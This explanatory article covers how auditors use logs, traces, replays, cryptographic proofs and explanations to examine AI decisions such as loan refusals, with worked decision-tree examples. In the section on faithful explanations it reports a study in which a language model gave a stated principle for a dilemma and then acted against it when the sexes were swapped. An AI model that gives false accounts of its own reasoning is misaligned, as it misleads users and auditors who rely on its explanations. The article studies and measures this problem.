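# What auditors can recover from the recorded workings of decision trees and neural networks

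## What can be recorded about an AI decision, and what do auditors ask of it?

An audit of an AI decision examines, usually after the event, how a computer system turned the facts of a case into an output. Suppose a lender's software refuses a loan and the applicant complains. The auditor, who may work for the lender, a regulator or a court, might find only the application and the word "refused" on file. The file could also contain a copy of the software, a list of every step the software took on this application, and a letter giving the applicant a reason. A computer can keep all of this down to the last intermediate number, a level of detail no human loan officer could supply. Research in explainable AI and guidance from regulators both address whether such detail amounts to an explanation.

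### Models, trees and networks

A model here is a procedure that turns a set of facts into an output, such as "refuse" or a probability of default. Each input, such as income or the age of a bank account, is called a feature. Developers usually choose the procedure's general form and then run a training algorithm, which sets the details so that the outputs match past cases as closely as possible. For a lender, the past cases are its old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. A trained model can therefore contain patterns that nobody at the lender chose or has read, which is much of the reason for auditing it.

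A decision tree is a model made of tests. The computation starts at the first test, called the root, and each result leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds the output. Tests and leaves are both called nodes. An input's decision path is the sequence of tests applied to it from the root to a leaf. During training, the algorithm chooses one test at a time, picking the feature and cut-off that best separate the past cases.

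Consider a lender with a very small tree. It uses three features, each of which is 1 if true and 0 if false:

- x1: the applicant has missed a payment
- x2: the applicant has high debt
- x3: the applicant's account is new

The lender refuses a loan if at least one of three conditions is true. The applicant has missed a payment (x1), has high debt (x2) or has a new account (x3). The tree tests x1, x2 and x3 in that order. A 1 at any test leads to "refuse", a 0 leads to the next test, and a 0 at the last test leads to "accept". The applicant here is (0, 0, 1), so the lender refuses the loan because the account is new.

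A neural network works with sums where a tree works with tests. It consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function keeps the sum if it is positive and gives zero otherwise:

a = max(0, w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b)

The number a is the unit's activation. With incoming numbers 3 and 5, weights 0.2 and −0.1, and a constant of 0.4, the sum is 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.5, so the activation is 0.5. If the second incoming number were 12 instead of 5, the sum would be −0.2, so the activation would be zero and the unit would be off. The activations of one layer are the input of the next, and the last layer gives the output. Training starts from arbitrary weights and changes them in many small steps that reduce the error on the past cases. After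 training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations differ from one input to the next.

Size is one difference between the two kinds of model. Language models, the networks that produce text, can have hundreds of billions of weights. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives this scale as a reason why some explanation methods take too much computation to run on them. Another difference is that a node in the lender's tree has a readable label, "is the account new?", whereas a weight of −0.1 deep inside a network doesn't show by itself what it represents.

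### Four kinds of record

The smallest record in the lender's file is the event log, which holds the input as the model received it, the output, the model's version and the time. Some laws require operators to keep one. For the refused applicant, the entry would hold (0, 0, 1), "refuse", a version number and a date. It would show what the model decided but not how. The log has to cover more for software that takes many actions in a row, such as an AI agent, which completes tasks and uses tools with little human oversight. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to be able to reconstruct what happened when an agent behaves unexpectedly, and that the ICO points to logging as a means. The article also advises organisations to check that their logs show where and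 how people intervened, which would matter for a loan too if an officer could overrule the software.

The model itself can also be recorded, which means the tree with its tests or the network with all its weights, along with any code that prepares the input. That code is easy to forget. Somebody decided how much debt counts as "high", and the rule that sets x2 to 1 or 0 may be in a formula outside the tree. An auditor with a copy of the model can try other applicants on it, but the copy alone contains nothing about any particular applicant.

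An execution trace lists the intermediate steps by which the model turned one input into one output. A tree's trace is the decision path with the result of each test, and a network's is the activation of every unit. The trace of the lender's tree has three lines at most, but a full trace of one answer from a language model would be enormous, because the model computes new activations for every fragment of text. An operator does not need to save the trace when the model runs, because they can recompute it from the logged input and the right version of the model, provided that the computation repeats exactly.

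The letter to the applicant is a different kind of record, an explanation derived afterwards. A person or a separate procedure produces it, and it may be a sentence, a list of scores for the features, or a small model that imitates a large one. Researchers call it a post-hoc explanation when a procedure produces it from an already trained model. *Part 2* of the ICO's guidance on explaining AI, which is for technical teams, covers "supplementary tools" of this sort for "black box" systems, whose workings people cannot follow directly. The log, the model and the trace are parts or by-products of the computation, but an explanation is a claim about it and can be wrong even when everything else in the file is right.

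### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and an unfaithful one can be hard to notice. For example, developers might train a text generator on explanations written by people and then attach it to a finished model. The generator produces the kind of reason that people give, but nothing guarantees that the reason matches what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation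 may be the worst case in that situation.

Language models can give false reasons for their decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a dilemma put to GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, in which doing nothing kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model chose to do nothing, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, although the stated principle would have led to inaction both times. An auditor with only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the explanation, which the second run showed to be false. On average, the explanations in the study did help other models predict the behaviour of the model that gave them. Still, about 7 per cent of the explanations from the most advanced models, and about 15 per cent of those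 from two small ones, misled every model that tried to predict from them.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge by looking whether an explanation reflects how a model reached its output, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Evidence that users perform better with explanations doesn't show that the explanations are accurate either. In their made-up counterexample, a system highlights words in a text as the grounds for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and so perform better, even though every highlight is false. The argument has little force for the lender's tree, because anyone can compare an explanation with the tree's three tests. It applies to models too large to follow,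 which are the ones that most need explaining.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. In an erasure test, the tester deletes the words or features that an explanation marks as important and runs the model again, expecting the output to change. The test relies on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. The assumption plainly fails when either of two facts would have been enough for the output, because deleting one then changes nothing. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise further objections for language models. A model may still predict a text's sentiment after the tester has removed every word that expresses one, may respond to a missing comma, and may give different answers to the same prompt on two runs. A change in the output after an erasure may therefore be due less to the deleted words than to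 the damage to the text.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so each test relies on its own assumptions, and the results vary across tasks and models. An engineer can print every activation, but the printout doesn't show which numbers amount to a reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, instead of asking whether it is faithful. Their reason is that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. That seems right for large networks, but a short explanation can leave out most of a computation and still be exactly true of it.

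### What auditors ask

A faithful explanation may describe a bad rule, and auditors also care whether the rule is bad. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that an organisation followed good practice in designing and using its system, from outcome-based explanations, which clarify the result of a particular decision in everyday language. Both can address the same concern, such as fairness. The process-based explanation would include the results of the lender's tests for bias across groups of applicants, while the outcome-based explanation would tell this applicant whether similar people received the same decision. An execution trace can contribute only to the outcome-based explanation. The guidance lists auditors among its audiences and notes that each audience may need a different level of detail.

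The guidance sets out good practice and is not a statutory code. The ICO wrote it with The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Hackston (2021), in *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*, dates its publication to May 2020. A notice on the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* states that the ICO placed the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The code is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report published on 13 November under the regulator's new name, the Information Commission's Office, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and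 automated decisions as "forthcoming".

For the refused loan, an auditor's questions come down to six.

1. Did this model produce this output? The auditor has to tie the refusal to one version of the model and one input, and to rule out a later edit or an officer's override.
2. Which facts sufficed for it? An answer is a sufficient reason: a set of features whose values guarantee the output whatever the others are.
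3. What change would have altered it? Here the answer is a contrastive explanation, a set of features that, if changed, could change the output. The ICO expects people to use such information to challenge a decision or to get a better one next time.
4. Does the model treat other cases alike? The ICO suggests a comparison with someone of similar characteristics but a different ethnicity or gender.
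5. Does the model use a protected trait, or a proxy for one? Protected traits are those, such as ethnicity, on which the law restricts discrimination. A proxy is a feature that carries information about another, as a postcode can about ethnicity, so the absence of a protected trait from the input does not settle the question.
6. Was the rule justified? The ICO asks designers to consider whether the correlations that a model has learned are justifiable.

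Auditors need the most information from outside the file when they ask whether a decision was justified. Whether a lender should refuse people because their accounts are new depends on how such borrowers have repaid in the past, whether the old loans resemble the new ones, and what the lender owes to people who have had no time to build a history. None of that is in the tree, which contains only three tests and the outputs they lead to.

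## Can a recorded decision be replayed exactly?

The simplest check on a record is to run the model again on the same input and compare the outputs. This is easy for the lender's tree, which compares whole numbers. The input (0, 0, 1) leads to "refuse" on any computer, so an auditor who gets "accept" knows that something in the file is wrong. A language model is harder to rerun, partly because more things affect its output and partly because its arithmetic can give different results between runs.

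### What to keep

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint on proving to customers what a hosted language model did, sets out what fixes a response. Much of it never appears in the visible request or answer. An operator who wants to replay a decision later has to keep:

- **The processed input.** For the loan this means the values of x1, x2 and x3, not the application form. For a language model it means the exact sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads and writes, including any hidden instructions that the operator's software added.
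- **The weights, in the number format in which they ran.** Operators often round weights to fewer digits to save memory, and the rounded model can give different answers.
- **The code.** This covers the software that prepares the input and runs the model, down to the versions of its libraries, and a note of the type of processor.
- **The settings.** Examples are the rule for when to stop writing and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token.
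- **The random seed.** Software derives its "random" choices from this number, so the same seed gives the same choices.
- **Whatever tools and searches returned.** If the system looked up the applicant at a credit agency, a second query today would return today's data. A document that the system retrieved may have changed too.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed makes only the random sampling of tokens repeatable. At temperature zero there is no sampling, because the model scores every possible next token and the software picks the highest-scoring one. Hosted models still give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero.

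The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. Every addition can round in this way, so the order of the additions matters:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A unit in a large network adds up thousands of products, and a different order can change the last digits of its activation.

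Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that when a language model is producing text, the order of addition changes with the number of requests the server is processing together. Large networks mostly run on GPUs, processors with many cores that work in parallel. The lab rejects the common explanation that the order in this case depends on when each core happens to finish. When it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results agreed to the last bit. But a server processes requests from several customers in a batch, and the small programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, split up their sums differently for small and large batches to keep all the cores busy. The same row of numbers gave one result when the lab multiplied it alone and another when it multiplied it along with 2,047 others. A customer can't control how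 busy the server is, and the batch size doesn't appear in the customer's request.

The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, an openly published model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

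The choice there was harmless, but it could be equally close when a model has to write "accept" or "refuse". If a replay then contradicts the log, the auditor cannot tell at once whether somebody altered the record or the model had scored the two words almost equally. Repeating the replay with several batch sizes would help. If the answer changes with the batch size, it depended on how many other customers were using the server, and the applicant would have good reason to complain.

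### What exact repetition costs

The lab fixed this by rewriting the kernels to add in the same order whatever the batch size. Attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens, needed the most work. A standard kernel divides the earlier tokens evenly into as many pieces as will keep the cores busy, perhaps four pieces of 250 for 1,000 tokens. The new kernel always cuts pieces of 256, which here leaves a remainder of 232, so the order of the sums no longer depends on the load. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. On the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention kernel.

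Later work has reduced the overhead or shifted most of it to the requests that need exact repetition. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, built the lab's kernels into it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives the overhead in SGLang as about 34 per cent, against about 62 per cent for the lab's own version. *LLM-42* (2026) argues against this approach because a single request for exact repetition forces its whole batch onto the slower kernels, and it reports a 56 per cent fall in throughput when this happened. Its method generates text with the fast kernels, checks the tokens, and goes back wherever the check fails, so most of the overhead falls on the requests that need exact repetition. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the ordinary kernels and pads the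 batches instead. This works because most of those kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch keeps its shape.

*Vosti* (2026) notes that the whole serving system has to behave repeatably, not just the kernels, because the scheduler and the cache decide what reaches them. Some models also send each token through only a few of their parts, called experts, and according to *DiFR* (2025) the choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the batch. Hardware is another difficulty, because an audit may take place years after the decision and the lab's guarantee holds only for one type of GPU and one version of the software. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes kernels whose order of addition depends only on the size of the problem, which would make results match across all types of GPU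 that correctly follow the common standard for 32-bit arithmetic.

An auditor often doesn't need an exact match. The auditor can, for example, feed the recorded answer back to the model token by token and check that each recorded token scores at or near the top, so a near tie at one token cannot change the rest of the replay. Such checks need the weights, the full prompt and, if the tokens were sampled randomly, the seed. A regulator might obtain all of these, but an ordinary customer of a hosted model would not.

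### Saving the trace or recomputing it

An operator could also save the whole execution trace when the model runs. Take a hypothetical language model with 80 layers, each of which passes on 8,192 activations per token, at 2 bytes per activation:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token

Storing one list of activations per layer for a case file and answer of 10,000 tokens would take about 13 GB, and the operations inside each layer produce many more activations. Song recorded ten points in each layer of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which took 0.82 MB per token, about 14 times as much as one list per layer would have taken. Recording also cut the model's output speed by 53 to 85 per cent. Song attributes most of the slowdown to a recorder that halted the server at each step to copy data, and later replaced that recorder with one that does not halt the server.

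Recomputing the trace requires the weights and the input. By a common rule of thumb for this kind of network (12 × layers × width²), the hypothetical model has about 64 billion weights, which take 129 GB at 2 bytes each. The operator stores them once per model version. The 10,000 tokens take 40 kB at 4 bytes each, roughly 330,000 times less than the trace. Ten saved traces would take more space than the weights. For anyone who can make the replay exact, recomputing clearly takes less storage per decision. Saving a trace makes most sense for a few high-stakes decisions on systems where nobody can make the replay exact.

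### Proof without disclosure

A replay requires access to the model, which a company may refuse to give. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. The lender can first commit to its tree by publishing a short string, a kind of fingerprint, computed from the tree's file and a secret random number. It cannot later produce a different tree with the same fingerprint, and outsiders cannot work out the tree from the fingerprint. If the fingerprint were computed from the file alone, outsiders could try every small tree until one matched. The lender can then issue a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here, the proof would show that the tree with this fingerprint turns (0, 0, 1) into "refuse".

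In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues make a legal argument for using these tools to prove procedural regularity, meaning that an authority fixed its rules in advance and applied the same rules in every case. An agency would commit to its rule before deciding any case and attach to each decision a proof that the committed rule produced it. The talk abstract *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* (Max Planck Institute for Informatics) describes a protocol that combines commitments and proofs into audit logs whose integrity anyone can verify. Kroll and colleagues also argue that disclosing source code, which critics of automated decisions often demand, is often neither necessary nor sufficient, and that it can do harm, for example by showing tax cheats how the authority selects returns for audit.

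A proof that a model's output was computed correctly covers a few comparisons for a decision tree but billions of multiplications for a language model. The prover writes the computation as equations between whole numbers, commits to the intermediate values, and answers random challenges that a false value would almost certainly fail. Floating-point arithmetic is poorly suited to this method, so *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) replaces the original network with a whole-number version that has exactly one correct result at every step. In a test on Wikipedia text, the two versions ranked the same next token highest at 86.3 per cent of positions. A proof about the whole-number version is evidence about a customer's answer only if the operator used that version to produce it.

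Costs have fallen enough that an auditor could consider proofs for selected cases. Solberg proved 4,096 tokens of a model with about 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The proof is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 such proofs would leak the weights of a secret model, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It handles a model of about 400 billion weights with proofs of about 19 MB, but by default each proof checks a single token, which might be enough if the decision is the one word "refuse". Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a fast server needs to read the same input.

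Checking only a sample of the computation takes far less time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an older system, zkLLM, to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. Its own method commits to the trace in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals a small part of it, about 3.4 MB, which a checker verifies in 12 milliseconds. Song's system also uses samples. It leaves the original floating-point model unchanged, because it recomputes each sampled step from the recorded inputs and accepts any result within a set margin for rounding. At its default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. A customer who suspects that the provider has substituted a cheaper model may accept that tolerance, but it is useless for a loan decision because changing a single word can reverse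 the outcome.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires much less than a replayable record. Article 12, in the text adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, detect substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. These logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

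Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to keep the logs under their control. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and banks keep them with the records that financial law requires. None of the three articles requires anyone to keep the weights, the seed or the results of tool calls, so a lender could comply with all three and still be unable to rerun a decision.

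The logging duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use. National Law Review lists credit assessment among those uses. For high-risk systems tied to EU product safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. A type of system lawfully on the market before the cut-off stays exempt while its design remains unchanged, so an old credit model could remain exempt for years.

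The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order operators to keep all the data and documents it needs to assess compliance. These could include weights and traces. The power mainly covers systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model and systems within very large online platforms.

### What an exact replay proves

If the lender kept everything and the replay matches to the last bit, the auditor knows that this version of the model turns this input into this output. The match doesn't prove that the model did so on the day of the decision, because the lender could have changed the model afterwards and rewritten the log to fit. Publishing a cryptographic commitment to the model before the decision rules out a later change to the model, and publishing one to the input and output at the time of the decision rules out a later change to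 the log. Neither a replay nor a commitment would reveal that a loan officer overrode the model's output.

The replay uses the facts as the lender entered them. If the applicant has held the account for ten years but a clerk mistakenly typed 1 for x3, the tree will refuse the loan again on every run, and a zero-knowledge proof of the refusal would still be valid. For the same reason, Song says that a proof cannot show whether what outside tools return is true.

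A single replay also does not show which facts were sufficient for the refusal, what change would have altered it, or whether the model treats similar applicants alike. To answer those questions, an auditor must run the model on other inputs. An auditor with a copy of the model can do this as often as time allows, but if the lender keeps the model secret and provides only a proof, the auditor cannot do it at all.

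Even unlimited runs would not show whether new accounts are more common among recent immigrants, which would make x3 a proxy for ethnicity or nationality. They also would not show whether the rule was justified, because a bad rule can be applied with procedural regularity. A lender that rejects everyone with a new account can prove each time that it treated them all the same.

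## What does the path through one decision tree explain?

When an auditor replays the lender's tree, the trace is the decision path: no missed payment, no high debt, new account, refuse. It lists exactly the tests the computer carried out, in order and with readable labels. Such a record should be among the easiest to use as an explanation, but two of its three tests have no bearing on the refusal, because the lender would have refused this applicant whatever the answers to the first two.

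### The case for models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations making decisions about matters such as bail and medical care should use models that people can read, instead of training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. Her main argument is that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful to an opaque model, because an explanation that matched the model on every input could replace it. If the explanation matches on 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody can tell from the explanation which people those are.

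A formula can also match a model's outputs without using the same inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple formula that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a formula that uses race can imitate a model that doesn't. Outsiders could not inspect COMPAS to settle the dispute. If COMPAS had been a published decision tree, anyone could have searched it for a test on race.

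Many people assume that readable models predict less well. Rudin calls this a myth for data that come as tables of meaningful features, such as incomes and debts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more from reading the models and correcting the data. For arrests in Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced a list of rules with error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person:

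1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Fewer inputs also mean fewer clerical errors. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, well over half of COMPAS files will contain at least one mistake. Auditors can also see which factors a readable model leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

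Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes largely from her own projects and one county's data. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025), which Rudin co-authored, makes the more careful claim that well-optimised single trees "can approach" the accuracy of ensembles. Ensembles combine many trees and are often the most accurate models for tables. A single tree may therefore still be less accurate, and even a small difference might matter to a lender with millions of loans.

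Rudin proposes a legal rule that nobody may deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal, puts the burden of proof on the deployer, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely, if ever, qualify for such decisions. Under a weaker version, organisations would only have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Rudin concedes that readable models can take more expertise and computing time to build, and that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies out of useful markets.

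### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

The path through a tree is faithful by construction, but an auditor also wants to know which facts sufficed for the refusal and what change would have altered it. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give both questions exact answers. Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, and let v be the applicant's input, with output c = f(v). A set S of features is a sufficient reason if:

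for every input x, if xi = vi for all i in S, then f(x) = c

The set of all features always passes this test, so the useful sufficient reasons are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if anyone takes out a single feature. A set C of features is a contrastive explanation if:

for some input x, xi = vi for all i outside C, and f(x) ≠ c

Again the minimal sets are the useful ones. For the refused applicant, (0, 0, 1), the set {x3} is a sufficient reason. With x3 fixed at 1 there are four possible inputs, (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and the tree gives "refuse" for all four. The same set is also a contrastive explanation, because changing x3 to 0 gives (0, 0, 0), which the tree accepts. Other applicants have different answers:

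| Applicant | Output | Features on the path | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | refuse | x1, x2, x3 | {x3} | {x3} |
| (1, 0, 1) | refuse | x1 | {x1} and {x3} | {x1, x3} |
| (0, 0, 0) | accept | x1, x2, x3 | {x1, x2, x3} | {x1}, {x2} and {x3} |

The applicant (1, 0, 1) has missed a payment and has a new account. The path is too short here because it ends at the first test and never tests for a new account. If the lender's letter mentions only the missed payment, the applicant may wait for it to drop off the record, apply again with another new account, and be refused again. The contrastive explanation {x1, x3} would have shown them that both facts had to change.

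In every row, each minimal sufficient reason shares at least one feature with each contrastive explanation. This always holds, because otherwise someone could change the output by altering only the contrastive features, even though the unchanged sufficient reason guarantees the old output.

Both definitions cover every combination of values, including impossible ones such as an 18-year-old with thirty years of credit history. A guarantee that covers impossible applicants may need more features than one that covers only real people. One of the methods in Izza and colleagues lets the auditor add rules that exclude such combinations. A sufficient reason also doesn't weight its features, whereas some attribution methods would give them Shapley scores for the same refusal.

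### Why paths contain more than the reason

The lender could shorten this applicant's path to one test by testing x3 first, but an applicant whose only failing is high debt would then have to pass through all three tests. Izza and colleagues prove that no order of tests avoids this problem when the rule gives 1 if at least one of m features is 1, and the tree follows the rule exactly and never repeats a test whose result it already has.

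1. The tree must test some feature first. If that feature is 1, the output is settled and the branch ends in a leaf.
2. If the feature is 0, the output depends on whether any of the other m − 1 features is 1. This is the same rule with one feature fewer, so the tree must test another feature, with the same two results.
3. The argument repeats until one feature is left. The tree is therefore a single chain of m tests, whatever order the training algorithm picked.
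4. Consider the input in which only the last feature on the chain is 1. Its path contains all m tests, but the last feature alone is a sufficient reason.

A lender with 20 separate grounds for refusal would therefore refuse some applicants after a path of 20 tests, although the reason involves only one feature. The number of unneeded tests on a path can grow without limit as features are added, even in the smallest possible tree.

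Rudin's favourite example has the same property. For a woman of 40 with five prior offences, the computer checks her age and sex against the first rule, then her age and prior offences against the second, and predicts an arrest at the third. Anyone with more than three prior offences gets that prediction from one rule or another, so her age and sex make no difference, though a judge who read only the trace could easily think they did.

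Izza and colleagues call a path redundant if a sufficient reason can leave out at least one of its features. They found that 55 to 75 per cent of paths were redundant in published "optimal sparse" trees, which should have some of the shortest paths because their developers search for the best balance of accuracy and size. That range comes from only four small trees, in which 18 of 29 paths were redundant. BinOCT, another program that searches for optimal trees, produced one tree with 28 per cent redundant paths and one with 75 per cent.

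The 60 per cent figure in the same paper describes a single path through a tree that classifies positions in noughts and crosses. The path tests the centre and the four corners, but two of the corners are enough to determine the output. The researchers kept those two fixed, tried all eight combinations of the other three squares and got the same output each time, so three of the five features were redundant.

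*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, measured redundancy in trees trained on dozens of public datasets with two programs. On average, 32.1 per cent of paths were redundant with Interpretable AI, a commercial program that the researchers limited to six tests per path, and 46.9 per cent with ITI, which grew deeper trees. (The 2022 paper's table for ITI repeats the figures for Interpretable AI, apparently by mistake, and the 2020 paper has the right ones.) On a dataset about lending, 73 per cent of the 23 paths from Interpretable AI and 69 per cent of the 254 from ITI were redundant. On a dataset of handwritten digits, none of the 61 paths from Interpretable AI was redundant.

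The most extreme paths appeared in very deep trees. One path through a tree for thyroid data had 40 tests, while the shortest sufficient reason that the researchers found for it had 5 features. The 2022 paper reports that the surplus is in some cases more than seven times the number of needed features, but the highest ratio in its table is exactly seven, with 35 surplus tests to 5 features. A path can test the same feature several times, as one path with 16 tests must have done in a dataset with only 12 features, so some of the surplus is repetition. If a path tests whether income is below £50,000 and later whether it is below £30,000, a "yes" to the second test makes the first unnecessary, and an auditor can merge the two without looking at the rest of the tree.

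### Removing the surplus

Dropping a whole feature takes more work. Izza and colleagues start from the paths that lead to other outputs. Each of these paths requires a value the applicant doesn't have for at least one feature, or the applicant would have followed it. A set of features is sufficient if it includes at least one such feature from every one of these paths, because holding those features at the applicant's values rules out every other output.

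The lender's own tree is too simple to show the method at work, since only one of its paths leads to "accept". So consider a second lender, whose rule has the same form as an example in the 2020 paper. It accepts anyone who has a job and savings, and anyone who has property and a guarantor. Its tree tests for a job first. If there is a job it tests for savings, and it accepts if there are savings too. In all other cases it tests for property and then for a guarantor, and accepts only if the applicant has both. An applicant with a job, no savings, property and a guarantor passes through four tests and gets the loan. Four paths lead to "refuse":

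| Path to "refuse" | Features that rule it out for this applicant |
|---|---|
| no job, no property | job, property |
| no job, property, no guarantor | job, guarantor |
| job, no savings, no property | property |
| job, no savings, property, no guarantor | guarantor |

The auditor starts with every feature in the right-hand column (job, property and guarantor) and tries removing them one at a time. Without job, every row still contains at least one of the other two features, so job can be removed. Without property, the third row contains none of the remaining features, so property must stay. Guarantor must stay for the same reason, because of the fourth row. The result is {property, guarantor}, so this applicant would have got the loan with or without a job.

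The same table gives the contrastive explanations. Each row is a set of features that, if changed, could lead to a refusal, and the minimal sets are {property} and {guarantor}. The first two rows are not minimal because each contains one of these smaller sets.

Removing redundant features from a path takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows at most as a fixed power of the tree's size. Each feature needs one check against each of the other paths. In the 2020 experiments, removing the redundancy from a whole tree trained with Interpretable AI took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree. This speed depends on having a single tree, because the problem becomes computationally hard when many trees vote.

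The result can depend on the order in which the auditor removes features. Suppose the rows were {a, b} and {a, c}. An auditor who tries to remove a first ends up with {b, c}, while one who starts with b ends up with {a}. Both are minimal sufficient reasons. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every tree. Listing every minimal sufficient reason can also take a very long time, because there may be exponentially many. Contrastive explanations are easier to list in full, because there are at most as many of them as there are paths to other outputs.

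The method needs the whole tree. Suppose the second lender logged this applicant's path (job, no savings, property, guarantor, accept) and later deleted the tree. A third lender might refuse everyone without a job, and accept people with a job if they have savings or both property and a guarantor. Its tree could produce the same log entry. For the third lender, the sufficient reason is {job, property, guarantor}, and this applicant would be refused without a job. An auditor who has only the log cannot tell which of the two rules the lender used. The logged conditions guarantee the output, so the path is a sufficient reason, but the auditor cannot tell which conditions are surplus or derive any contrastive explanation from the path.

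### Is the full path still a correct account?

A defender of trees could reply that the full path is correct, even with its surplus steps. The computer did test for missed payments and high debt before it reached the new account. An explanation that leaves out those steps is shorter but describes the procedure less completely.

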